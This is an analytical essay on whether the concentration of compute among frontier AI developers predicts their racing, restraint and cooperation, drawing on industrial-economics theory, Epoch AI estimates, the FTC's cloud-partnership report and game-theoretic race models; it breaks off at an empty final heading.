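# Does the concentration of compute among a few AI developers predict how they behave?

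## What compute concentration is and what it is supposed to predict

Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, study and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training builds a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. Researchers also use compute for experiments, and the finished model uses more each time it responds to a customer's request. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies whose models are among the most capable, and together they use a large share of the world's AI compute. Compute concentration is the degree to which a few companies hold or use AI compute.

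Economists and political scientists have long asked how well the distribution of resources among rivals predicts their behaviour. For frontier AI, the question is whether the concentration of compute among a few developers predicts how fast they will go, whether they will hold back when the risks rise, and how they will deal with one another. Part of the answer matters even to people who never buy an AI model. A developer that hurries puts its own business at risk, but some of the danger, known as the hazard externality, falls on everyone else, and the developer has little commercial reason to take it into account.

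### Why compute serves as a measure of power

A developer with more compute can train larger models, try more ideas at once and serve more customers. It may still do badly, since data, methods and skilled staff matter too. Analysts focus on compute partly because it is much easier to observe than these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists three relevant properties of compute. Computing capacity is easy to count. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are also physical objects, so a seller or a government can keep them from a particular user, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a trained model.

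Compute is also expensive, and a developer that lacks it cannot quickly find a substitute. The supply chain for AI chips is highly inelastic, so output rises slowly even when buyers offer more money. A developer that wants twice as many chips has to wait for them, whatever it is willing to pay.

### Four things called concentration

People use the word for at least four different facts about an industry, and the four can move in opposite directions.

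The simplest is the number of developers at the frontier. Another is the inequality of their shares, for which the usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, square each company's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index reaches 10,000 when one company has everything and approaches zero when many companies have small, similar shares. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), treats a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and one between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated. Those thresholds help little when there are very few companies, because three developers with equal shares score 3,333 and any inequality among them raises the score.

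The lead, meaning how far the front developer is ahead of the next in time or capability, is something else again. Consider three imaginary developers, A, B and C, that hold all the compute between them:

| Shares of A, B and C (%) | HHI | Gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3,333 | none |
| 42, 40, 18 | 3,688 | 2 points |
| 48, 30, 22 | 3,688 | 18 points |

The lower two rows have the same number of companies and the same HHI, but in one B has about as much compute as A, and in the other A has 1.6 times B's compute. If a close race makes developers careless, they should behave differently in the two cases, and the HHI would not predict that difference. Even the gap in shares is only a rough guide to A's lead, because B may get more capability out of each chip.

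Finally, the suppliers of compute can be concentrated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a few companies dominate several key steps in making AI chips: design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns. Even a hundred developers of equal size could all depend on one chip maker. Supplier concentration gives someone other than the developers a say over which systems get built, when and by whom, so any effect it has on developers' behavior is separate from the effect of their own shares of compute.

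### What counts as conduct

Conduct here means what a developer does, which divides into strategy, restraint and cooperation. Strategy is how the developer competes, including how much it spends, what it builds and how quickly. A usable indicator is the time between its successive frontier models. Restraint is moving more slowly than it could, or not releasing a model it could release, for the sake of safety. The indicator is how long it holds back a model that is otherwise ready. It is hard to tell whether a model is otherwise ready, because a company that delays a release for lack of chips may say it did so for safety.

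*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, defines cooperation as each developer maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development on the understanding that the others will do the same. This meaning is narrower than the one in ordinary competition law, where the word suggests a cartel. Developers can still compete fiercely over everything else. The observable sign of cooperation is that a developer accepts a safety commitment its rivals also accept, and keeps it even after doing so puts it at a disadvantage. Cooperation differs from restraint because a developer with no rivals could still show restraint but would have nobody to cooperate with.

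### What "predicts" requires

Compute concentration predicts a developer's conduct, such as whether it will delay its next model, if two conditions hold. First, conduct must vary with concentration, across developers or over time. Second, adding concentration must improve an analyst's forecasts of cases she has not yet seen, when she already knows the field's norms and governance and has some idea of its shared expectations. Norms are what members of the field regard as acceptable. Governance is the laws, the regulators and the company's own binding rules. Shared expectations are what developers believe their rivals will do and expect of them.

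The second test is much harder, and economists who studied profits sometimes skipped it. In *Concentration and Profit Rates*, Cort and Singamsetti describe a strong form of the idea that concentration raises profits, in which its influence is so dominant that comparing the two alone should reveal it. To test the weaker claim that concentration is one influence among several, an economist has to account for the others.

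All frontier AI developers belong to the same industry, so at any given time the number of developers and the HHI are the same for each of them. Comparing developers can therefore test only whether conduct varies with a company's own share or lead. Studying the effect of a change in the number of developers requires following the industry over time or looking at other industries. Following frontier AI over time is difficult because its history is short, and laws, risks and public attention changed along with the compute.

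Prediction also does not establish causation. A developer with a rich backer may have many chips and a large safety team. Its share of compute would then predict careful testing, but taking away half its chips might not change the safety team. Concentration causes conduct only if changing the concentration, with everything else held constant, would change what developers do.

Concentrated compute may instead only make some conduct possible. A developer six months ahead can wait four months and stay ahead, but it may choose not to. If this is compute's only effect, developers without a lead should show little restraint, while those with a lead should vary widely between restraint and haste.

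### Bain and Demsetz on structure and conduct

In the mid-twentieth century, industrial economists debated whether market concentration predicts how firms behave. Joe Bain held that the structure of a market (how many sellers there are, how unequal they are, and how well protected they are against newcomers) shapes firms' conduct, which in turn shapes prices, profits and output. Bain (1951), in *Relation of Profit Rate to Industry Concentration*, looked for a link between concentration and profit in American manufacturing from 1936 to 1940. According to Panhans (2023), in *The Rise, Fall, and Legacy of the Structure-Conduct-Performance Paradigm*, Bain's 1959 textbook reported that profits averaged 11.8 per cent where the eight largest firms controlled more than 70 per cent of the market, and 7.5 per cent where they controlled less. Within each group, profits did not rise with concentration.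 Bain concluded that there were two kinds of oligopoly, one concentrated enough for monopoly pricing to usually succeed and one close to competition.

Cort and Singamsetti object that business cycles strongly influenced the years 1936 to 1940, so Bain's 1951 result may partly reflect which industries swing most with the economy. A bigger problem for the present question is that Bain's statistical work, as he admitted, left conduct "substantially unascertained", because firms do not publish their understandings with one another. He related industry structure directly to profits, and his claims about behaviour came from case studies of light bulbs, oil, cigarettes and steel. Inferring the safety of AI models directly from compute shares would likewise leave out how developers behave.

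Harold Demsetz challenged the inference itself, arguing in *Why Regulate Utilities* (1968) that the supposed relation between concentration and competition "cannot be derived from existing theoretical considerations". He chose utilities as his test because economies of scale there can leave a single producer, the case where the theory should be strongest. His better-known reply came in *Industry Structure, Market Rivalry, and Public Policy* (1973). Essential Scholars (2023), in a chapter on the economists of the University of California, Los Angeles, traces it to a remark he heard at a Chicago club, that General Motors was the only car company making money. Demsetz reasoned that if this were true, concentration as such could not explain high profits in the car industry, because the smaller car makers were in the same concentrated industry and made none. On his account, General Motors was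 better at making and selling cars, and firms that perform better grow large.

Conduct can therefore shape market structure. Peltzman (1977) described how this might happen when a new technology favours large producers. The old technology becomes obsolete, the industry grows more concentrated, prices fall or at least do not rise, and the successful firms earn more, all without collusion. The same could plausibly happen among AI developers, since the company that builds the better model wins customers and investors and buys more chips with their money. A correlation between compute and conduct would then be a sign that certain conduct pays. It might be good enough for forecasting, at least while the conditions that made the conduct pay persist, but it would be a poor basis for breaking up the large developers or protecting them.

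Bain worried about concentration because a monopolist restricts output and raises the price, which hurts buyers. But a dominant frontier AI developer that released fewer models more slowly would be doing what advocates of pacing ask for, which is to deliberately slow capability development so that safety work can keep up. Askell and colleagues draw a related distinction between price wars, which companies would like to escape but which benefit the public, and races that erode safety, which can hurt companies and the public alike.

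### Waltz and Wendt on power and expectations

Scholars of international relations have studied another form of this problem. Kenneth Waltz explained the behaviour of states by the structure of the system they live in. The system is anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above the states, and capabilities are distributed within it in a certain way, for example between two great powers or among five. Waltz (2000) argued that competition among several powers is more complicated than competition between two because there is more uncertainty about their relative strength.

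Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, replied that this definition of structure "predicts little about state behavior". It does not predict, for instance, whether two states will be friends or enemies. In his example, British missiles have a different significance for the United States than Soviet missiles do. American power likewise has a different meaning for Canada than for Cuba, despite their similar structural positions. Wendt allowed that the distribution of power may always affect states' calculations, but he argued that how it does so depends on what states understand and expect of one another, which he called the "distribution of knowledge".

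Wendt also drew on a distinction between permissive and efficient causes from Waltz's own earlier work. Anarchy is a permissive cause of war because nothing in it prevents war. An efficient cause, such as a predatory state whose attack forces others to respond in kind, starts the fighting. Wendt objected that Waltz's later theory treated anarchy as both kinds of cause.

Fiammenghi, in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, criticises this use of Waltz, which Wendt took over from Richard Ashley, and calls the slogan of the title "true in a trivial sense". If every state had peaceful aims and declined to compete, none would have to. But no state can be sure of the others, and one aggressor is enough to make the rest compete. This uncertainty seems to be the crux, and it carries over to AI fairly well. A rival's new data centre is alarming if a developer expects the rival to race, that is, to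 develop as fast as possible for fear that others will arrive first. The same chips are much less alarming if the developer expects the rival to stop at a danger sign. But a developer that trusts four rivals and doubts a fifth may still feel that it has to hurry.

### The opposed hypotheses

One view is that developers race less and coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them. Askell and colleagues cite work on open-ended research races in which a larger lead gives the front-runner less incentive to trade safety for speed. With few rivals, there are also fewer people to persuade and fewer laboratories to monitor. Monitoring matters because, as the economist George Stigler (1964) pointed out about cartels, a member that can break an agreement in secret gains by doing so, and having few members does not help if nobody can tell who is cheating. Having few developers would also make it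 easier for them to fix prices.

The contrary view holds that fewer developers face less scrutiny and fight harder for a larger prize. Customers with nowhere else to go cannot punish an unsafe product by leaving. Askell and colleagues accept that a company able to keep all future competitors out would probably have weaker market incentives for responsible development, though still some. They also cite a model in which a monopolist outspends its challengers on research to avoid having to share the market, and another in which, under some conditions, the companies behind invest to catch up. If being first is worth a great deal, having one rival instead of five may only make the contest more personal. (If being first is worth little, as in industries where late entrants do well by learning from the pioneers, the case for expecting a race weakens whatever the concentration.)

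These two views can both be right because they use "concentration" in different senses. A single developer far ahead may relax, while two evenly matched developers may compete harder than six would. Formal models of races specify these conditions more precisely.

The remaining hypothesis is that concentration matters little once expectations and rules are known. Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation, none of which is the number of developers: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, little exposure if others fail to reciprocate, little advantage from exploiting those who cooperate, and large shared losses if everybody defects. They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not all race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made safety failures expensive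 for the companies responsible. On this hypothesis, a new law or a collapse of trust should change developers' behaviour even if their shares of compute stay the same, and a large shift in compute should have little effect if the rules and trust hold.

This hypothesis is hard to test because concentration may help produce the rules and developers' expectations of one another. A few rich companies can lobby effectively, and a developer with a long lead has less to fear from a rival that breaks a commitment. Adding compute concentration to a forecast that already accounts for the rules and expectations might therefore not improve it, even if concentration had shaped both.

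## How concentrated compute is, and who rents it from whom

Testing any of these hypotheses requires figures for compute, but the companies publish few. The fullest public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI. It counts the chips a company owns separately from the chips it uses, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta own far more than their AI laboratories use.

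### Who owns the chips

Both sets of estimates use H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's figure. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit ignores differences in memory and software, so it measures capacity for training models better than capacity for answering customers' requests.

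By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The industry calls these companies hyperscalers, after the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips Google designed itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

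The ownership estimates start from the chip makers' revenue. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. The estimate of the five companies' combined share is therefore more reliable than the split between, say, Amazon and Google, for which there is little evidence.

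These numbers put limits on the HHI for ownership. Google's 25 per cent contributes 625 points. The other four hold about 46 per cent, which adds about 530 points if they hold it equally and more if they do not, so the total is at least 1,150. Since none of the four owns as much as Google, the five together contribute at most about 1,700. Ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated by American antitrust standards, and a few large companies decide who else can use most of that compute.

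### How much each developer uses

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceXAI, which was called xAI until SpaceX bought it. It counts a developer as using all the chips available to it for research, training and running its models, including any that are temporarily idle. The table gives the median estimates for December 2025, with each developer's share of the five developers' total and of the roughly 16 million H100e that were probably operating worldwide.

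| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

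The quality of the evidence varies from row to row. Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia's chip models in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gives 1.64 million H100e, which is reassuringly close to the power-based estimate.

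Anthropic's figure is based mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor is an odd source for this estimate, and the estimate doesn't fit well with reported spending. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power as OpenAI, but it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on cloud computing in 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e, so a total above a million is plausible.

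For DeepMind the estimate is a chain of fractions. Google owned about 4.98 million H100e, of which perhaps 69 per cent were up and running, and DeepMind used perhaps 46 per cent of those. That last fraction could lie anywhere between 32 and 67 per cent, and Epoch AI admits that it took "significant guesswork". Meta poses the same problem, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements for its users run on the same kinds of chips as its AI laboratory, and Meta does not publish the split. SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because SpaceX has made specific statements about Colossus, its group of data centres near Memphis. (The documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median, 635,000, after allowing a one-in-three chance that part of a further phase was already running.)

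### Concentrated among five, spread out across the world

Among the five developers alone, the HHI is about 2,220, well above the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. About 4.5 developers of equal size would produce the same score (10,000 divided by the index). The merger guidelines of December 2023 lowered the threshold to 1,800, where it had stood before 2010 (Quillian and Nabili, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, 2025). The second Trump administration kept the guidelines, according to the law firm Vedder's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*.

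Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100e would have been operating by then if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two.

| Total against which the shares are taken | Share used by the five | Points the five add to the HHI |
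|---|---|---|
| The five developers' own compute, 6.1 million H100e | 100% | 2,220 |
| Operating worldwide, two-quarter delay, 12 million | 51% | 580 |
| Operating worldwide, one-quarter delay, 16 million | 38% | 325 |
| Sold worldwide, 20 million | 31% | 210 |

The last three rows leave out other users' contribution to the index, which is unlikely to be large. If users the size of SpaceXAI held all of the remaining 62 per cent in the 16 million case, the index would be about 560, still far below the 1,000 at which moderate concentration begins. An analyst using the same estimates for the same month can therefore call compute highly concentrated or hardly concentrated, depending on the denominator.

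Which one is right depends on the conduct she wants to predict. If she wants to know whether the leading developers will hurry because of one another, the five (or a similar list) are the relevant group, since chips used to recommend videos don't threaten OpenAI. If she wants to know whether restraint by the five would slow AI development as a whole, the other 62 per cent matters, because somebody else could train models on it. However, Epoch AI points out that long-term contracts tie up much of this compute, and that its likely users include smaller developers and makers of models for images, biology and robotics. The merger thresholds don't help her choose, because they apply only after an agency has defined the market by asking what customers could switch to.

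The index also depends on the choice of these five developers. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the leading Chinese laboratories could count as frontier developers too, and that the work began with American companies because Epoch's researchers know them better. Adding a sixth developer with half of SpaceXAI's compute would lower the index from 2,220 to about 2,035. Adding three such developers would lower it to about 1,730, and the group would no longer be highly concentrated.

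### Who is ahead

It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the probability that OpenAI had more is roughly 60%. Meta was probably not first, though the top of its range is above DeepMind's median.

Overlapping intervals can also make a ranking look less certain than it is. Anthropic's range overlaps with about half of OpenAI's, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, because evidence outside the model, such as how much money each company had raised, supports the same ranking. SpaceXAI was probably fifth.

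The order may also depend on how developers used their chips. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, including training, with about 900,000 H100e going to research. Alphabet's reported spending on shared AI research is weak evidence that DeepMind used about a million for the same purposes. If research compute determines how fast a developer can build its next model, DeepMind may have had more of the resource that matters most in a race, even if OpenAI had more chips in total.

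The estimates also depend on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers on chips that OpenAI does not control, and the estimate for OpenAI probably leaves these out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by as much as a quarter. Anthropic pays for the equivalent compute at its cloud partners, so the estimate for Anthropic includes it. According to Epoch AI, one reason this difference matters is that a developer cannot move chips from customers to research without operational control over them.

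The lead in compute is a poor variable to test in 2025, because the top two developers' estimated shares of the five's total differ by 2.6 percentage points and it is unclear which of them is ahead. The hypothesis that a front-runner relaxes when it is far ahead therefore has no clear front-runner to apply to.

### Whether use became more concentrated

Repeating the calculation for the end of 2024 gives an HHI of about 2,195 among the five developers, compared with 2,220 a year later. The 2024 figure uses Epoch AI's median estimates of 420,000 H100e for DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for SpaceXAI.

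That difference is far too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty in the estimates. The estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's compute in 2024 is a "fairly unprincipled guess", according to the documentation. Varying DeepMind's compute across its uncertainty interval, with the other developers held at their medians, moves the 2024 index between roughly 2,100 and 2,700. Although the index was stable, the developers' relative positions changed. Anthropic's compute grew 5.7-fold during 2025 and SpaceXAI's only threefold, so Anthropic rose from fourth to third and SpaceXAI fell further behind. The index cannot be extended back to 2023 because only OpenAI has a documented figure for that year (about 103,000 H100e).

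The change was clearer relative to the world total. The combined compute of the five grew about 4.2-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute about tripled. Their share of all the chips ever sold rose from about 22 to 31 per cent, and their contribution to a worldwide HHI roughly doubled, from a very low level. Ownership became more concentrated over nearly the same period. But Epoch AI notes that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth in Nvidia's sales at the very end of 2025, so the rise in ownership shares may not continue.

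The five cannot outgrow the rest indefinitely, because their share of the world's compute has a ceiling and their growth depends on investors' money. Epoch AI works through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 per cent within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. The projection assumes that investors keep funding this growth, and spending on AI data centres is approaching a trillion dollars a year.

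Estimates for 2026 are still incomplete. By the middle of the year, SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e, and Anthropic had added at least 480,000 at two sites, equal to about 40 per cent of its December total. In testimony cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected its compute bill for the year to reach $50 billion, about three times that of 2025. There is no comparable figure for DeepMind or Meta, so these numbers can't yet show whether the gaps between the five developers have narrowed or widened.

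### Renting from rivals

Most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use belong to companies that also build AI models, so a developer's share of compute use is a weak indicator of its independence.

| Developer | Main sources of compute | Outside suppliers that build large models themselves |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with newer deals at Google and Amazon | Microsoft, Google, Amazon |
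| Anthropic | Amazon and Google, joined in 2026 by SpaceX and CoreWeave | Amazon, Google, SpaceX |
| Google DeepMind | Google, which itself rents from SpaceX from October 2026 | SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, with rental deals at CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius | Google |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX, and Oracle in 2024 | none known |

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Over a year, that is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about another 280,000 H100e, although Google owns more AI compute than anyone else and rents some of it to Anthropic.

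A lease can quickly change how concentrated compute use is, even though no chips change owner. Moving 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures would raise the HHI among the five by nearly 130 points, about five times the change over all of 2025.

The SpaceX lease shows that a developer that owns a small share of compute can still grow quickly if it can pay to rent more. It is less clear what the deal shows about SpaceX's expectations. A company convinced that the first developer to build a much better model would take the whole market should be reluctant to lease a fifth of its chips to a competitor, so SpaceX may not expect such a race. But it may also have had more chips than it could use well, or have needed the money. SpaceX was enlarging Colossus 2 at the time, so the deal does not show that it had given up competing.

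Renting may also affect developers' restraint in a way that shares of compute use do not capture. If Google delays a model, it can use the idle chips for its search engine or rent them out. Anthropic has no similar business to use spare capacity, so where a contract requires it to pay regardless, each month of delay costs it money. Two developers with equal compute could therefore face different financial costs from waiting. This is an inference from how the companies are organised, and the compute data do not measure the effect.

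### What the FTC found in the contracts

The terms on which developers rent compute are mostly secret. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, made an exception by describing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC had ordered all five companies to answer questions and hand over documents. The report lists publicly reported investments of $13.75 billion from Microsoft, $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google.

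The contracts required the developers to spend much of that money on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called circular spending. In exchange, the developers got computing at a discount. The cloud companies received significant equity, rights to a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted or to be the exclusive or preferred supplier. The report also raised the possibility of a cloud company one day buying its partner developer outright.

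The finding most relevant to relations between developers is that cloud partners could see a developer's financial results, model performance and future infrastructure needs, and in some cases had access to its intellectual property or could place engineers inside the company. The FTC notes that all three cloud companies also develop AI models, so a supplier might use what it learns to build a competing product. The same access could in principle ease the problem Stigler described of cartel members having to monitor one another, because a company that hosts its rival's training runs is well placed to notice a sudden expansion. But the information flows mostly from developer to supplier. Google can learn a good deal about Anthropic's plans from what Anthropic orders, while Anthropic learns much less about DeepMind's.

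The staff also warned that cloud companies might limit the supply of compute to developers other than their partners, and that contracts and technical differences between clouds could make it expensive for a developer to leave. They said their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that a given term may not apply to all three partnerships. The report does not examine whether any cloud company used its rights to speed up or delay a model. Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

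Some of these ties have since loosened. In 2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. By 2026 OpenAI was renting from at least four other companies, and in April it renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft. Anthropic also added suppliers. Because ownership of compute is concentrated, developers still depend on hyperscalers as a group, but each new contract makes a developer less dependent on any one of them. Accounts of Microsoft's leverage written in 2024 therefore no longer describe OpenAI's position well.

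### Whether concentration causes early releases

The AI Now Institute is a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Its report *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) argues that concentration of compute gives cloud providers an incentive to protect their position by "racing to release products before they're ready for widespread use". If that is right, compute concentration should predict rushed releases.

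The claim has little support. Vipra and Myers West make it in the introduction without a source. They return to it near the end, where they describe "toxic competition" among cloud providers hurrying to keep a first-mover advantage, and the footnote there refers to an earlier text of their own with the same title. They give no release dates, no measure of whether a product was ready, and no comparison between companies with more and less compute.

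They have much better evidence for a related claim, that scarce compute ties developers to the companies that own it. They document deep discounts for AI laboratories, investments that come with cloud contracts, and start-ups' worries that a cloud provider will enter their market. They also report that competition for data-centre time was the most important reason Google merged its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. This evidence does not show that any developer released a model too soon.

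One of their own examples supports the opposite conclusion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that the company was so short of chips that it would be better if fewer people used its product. A developer that short of chips has a commercial reason to hold back, at least from adding customers, and would lose that reason if it had abundant compute.

The mechanism that Vipra and Myers West propose also depends on rivalry between several large companies, each afraid of losing ground to the others. Concentration alone is not enough, because a single cloud provider with no challengers would have no first-mover advantage to defend. Fear of rivals can also change much faster than a company's stock of chips. Google already had enormous computing resources before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Epoch AI, its leaders came to see such products as a threat to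 the existence of its search business in 2023, after a rival had shown what they could do.

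## Models of how the number of developers affects speed and safety

In a mathematical model, an economist can change the number of developers and keep everything else fixed, which is impossible with the industry's history. Economists who model races to build AI look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Their results depend on their assumptions, which differ, and they disagree even about whether an extra developer makes the others more or less careful.

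### Cutting corners to finish first

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Its only choice is its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weak team can beat a strong one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

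A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which matters only if the team wins, and each team wins with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

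s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. An extra team lowers everyone's safety because each team becomes less likely to be the one whose precautions count, while cutting corners improves its chances by as much as before.

In this formula, the number of teams matters only when multiplied by enmity. With µ = 1, five teams with e = 0.2 all choose complete safety, while two teams with e = 1 have a 50 per cent chance of disaster. An analyst who counted the teams but ignored their enmity would rank these two races in the wrong order. Enmity resembles the difference between friends and enemies that Wendt found missing from Waltz's theory, and counting chips would not reveal it.

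Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everybody's. Applying their formulas to two teams and five, with e = 0.5, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
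| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners on safety (a high µ) and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins. If it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. Extra teams lower the winner's safety on average because they shrink the average gap between the top two teams, which is µ/(n + 1). An analyst who could measure the lead Δ and the enmity e would learn nothing more about the winner's safety from the number of teams.

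The table also shows that having information never makes teams safer than having none, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. This result may not be robust. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work in which revealing capabilities reduces the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

Teams in this model don't buy compute. Each new team has its own capability and doesn't reduce that of the others, so adding a team is very different from breaking up a large developer.

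### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. For example, a chip running a safety experiment cannot train the next model at the same time. The first firm to build AGI receives an enormous reward, while a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it.

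If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its share to speed. The industry as a whole then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic once somebody builds it. Because total resources stay the same, this result is about concentration itself, and it favours having few firms.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm expects to lose from reaching AGI but races anyway. With fewer firms, it expects to gain. An example with invented numbers shows how racing at a loss can be rational. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, every firm loses 40 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 40 = −2.5, a loser's is −10, and every firm gets zero if nobody builds AGI. All of them would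 prefer that nobody built it, but a firm that expects a rival to go ahead is still 7.5 better off winning than losing. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports a similar explanation from Dziuda, that firms race because others are racing and a catastrophe would reach them whether or not they took part.

The harm from a catastrophe does not affect that comparison. If it were 4,000 instead of 40, winning would still beat losing by 7.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same argument to timing. Harm that appears in every player's payoff cancels out when each decides when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. This holds only if a firm's own choices do not change the chance of catastrophe. If hurrying makes a catastrophe more likely, the firm has a reason to care how bad it would be.

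Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It lowers the risk when the number of firms is below the critical market size, because they can use the extra resources to increase safety as well as capability, but raises the risk when the number is above it. A plausible explanation is that a firm expecting to gain from AGI has something to protect, while a firm expecting to lose mainly wants to avoid being beaten. A limit on chips could therefore make a race more dangerous if there are few firms and less dangerous if there are many. Whether five developers count as few or many depends on how large the prize and the danger are, and neither can be observed.

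### One more month of delay

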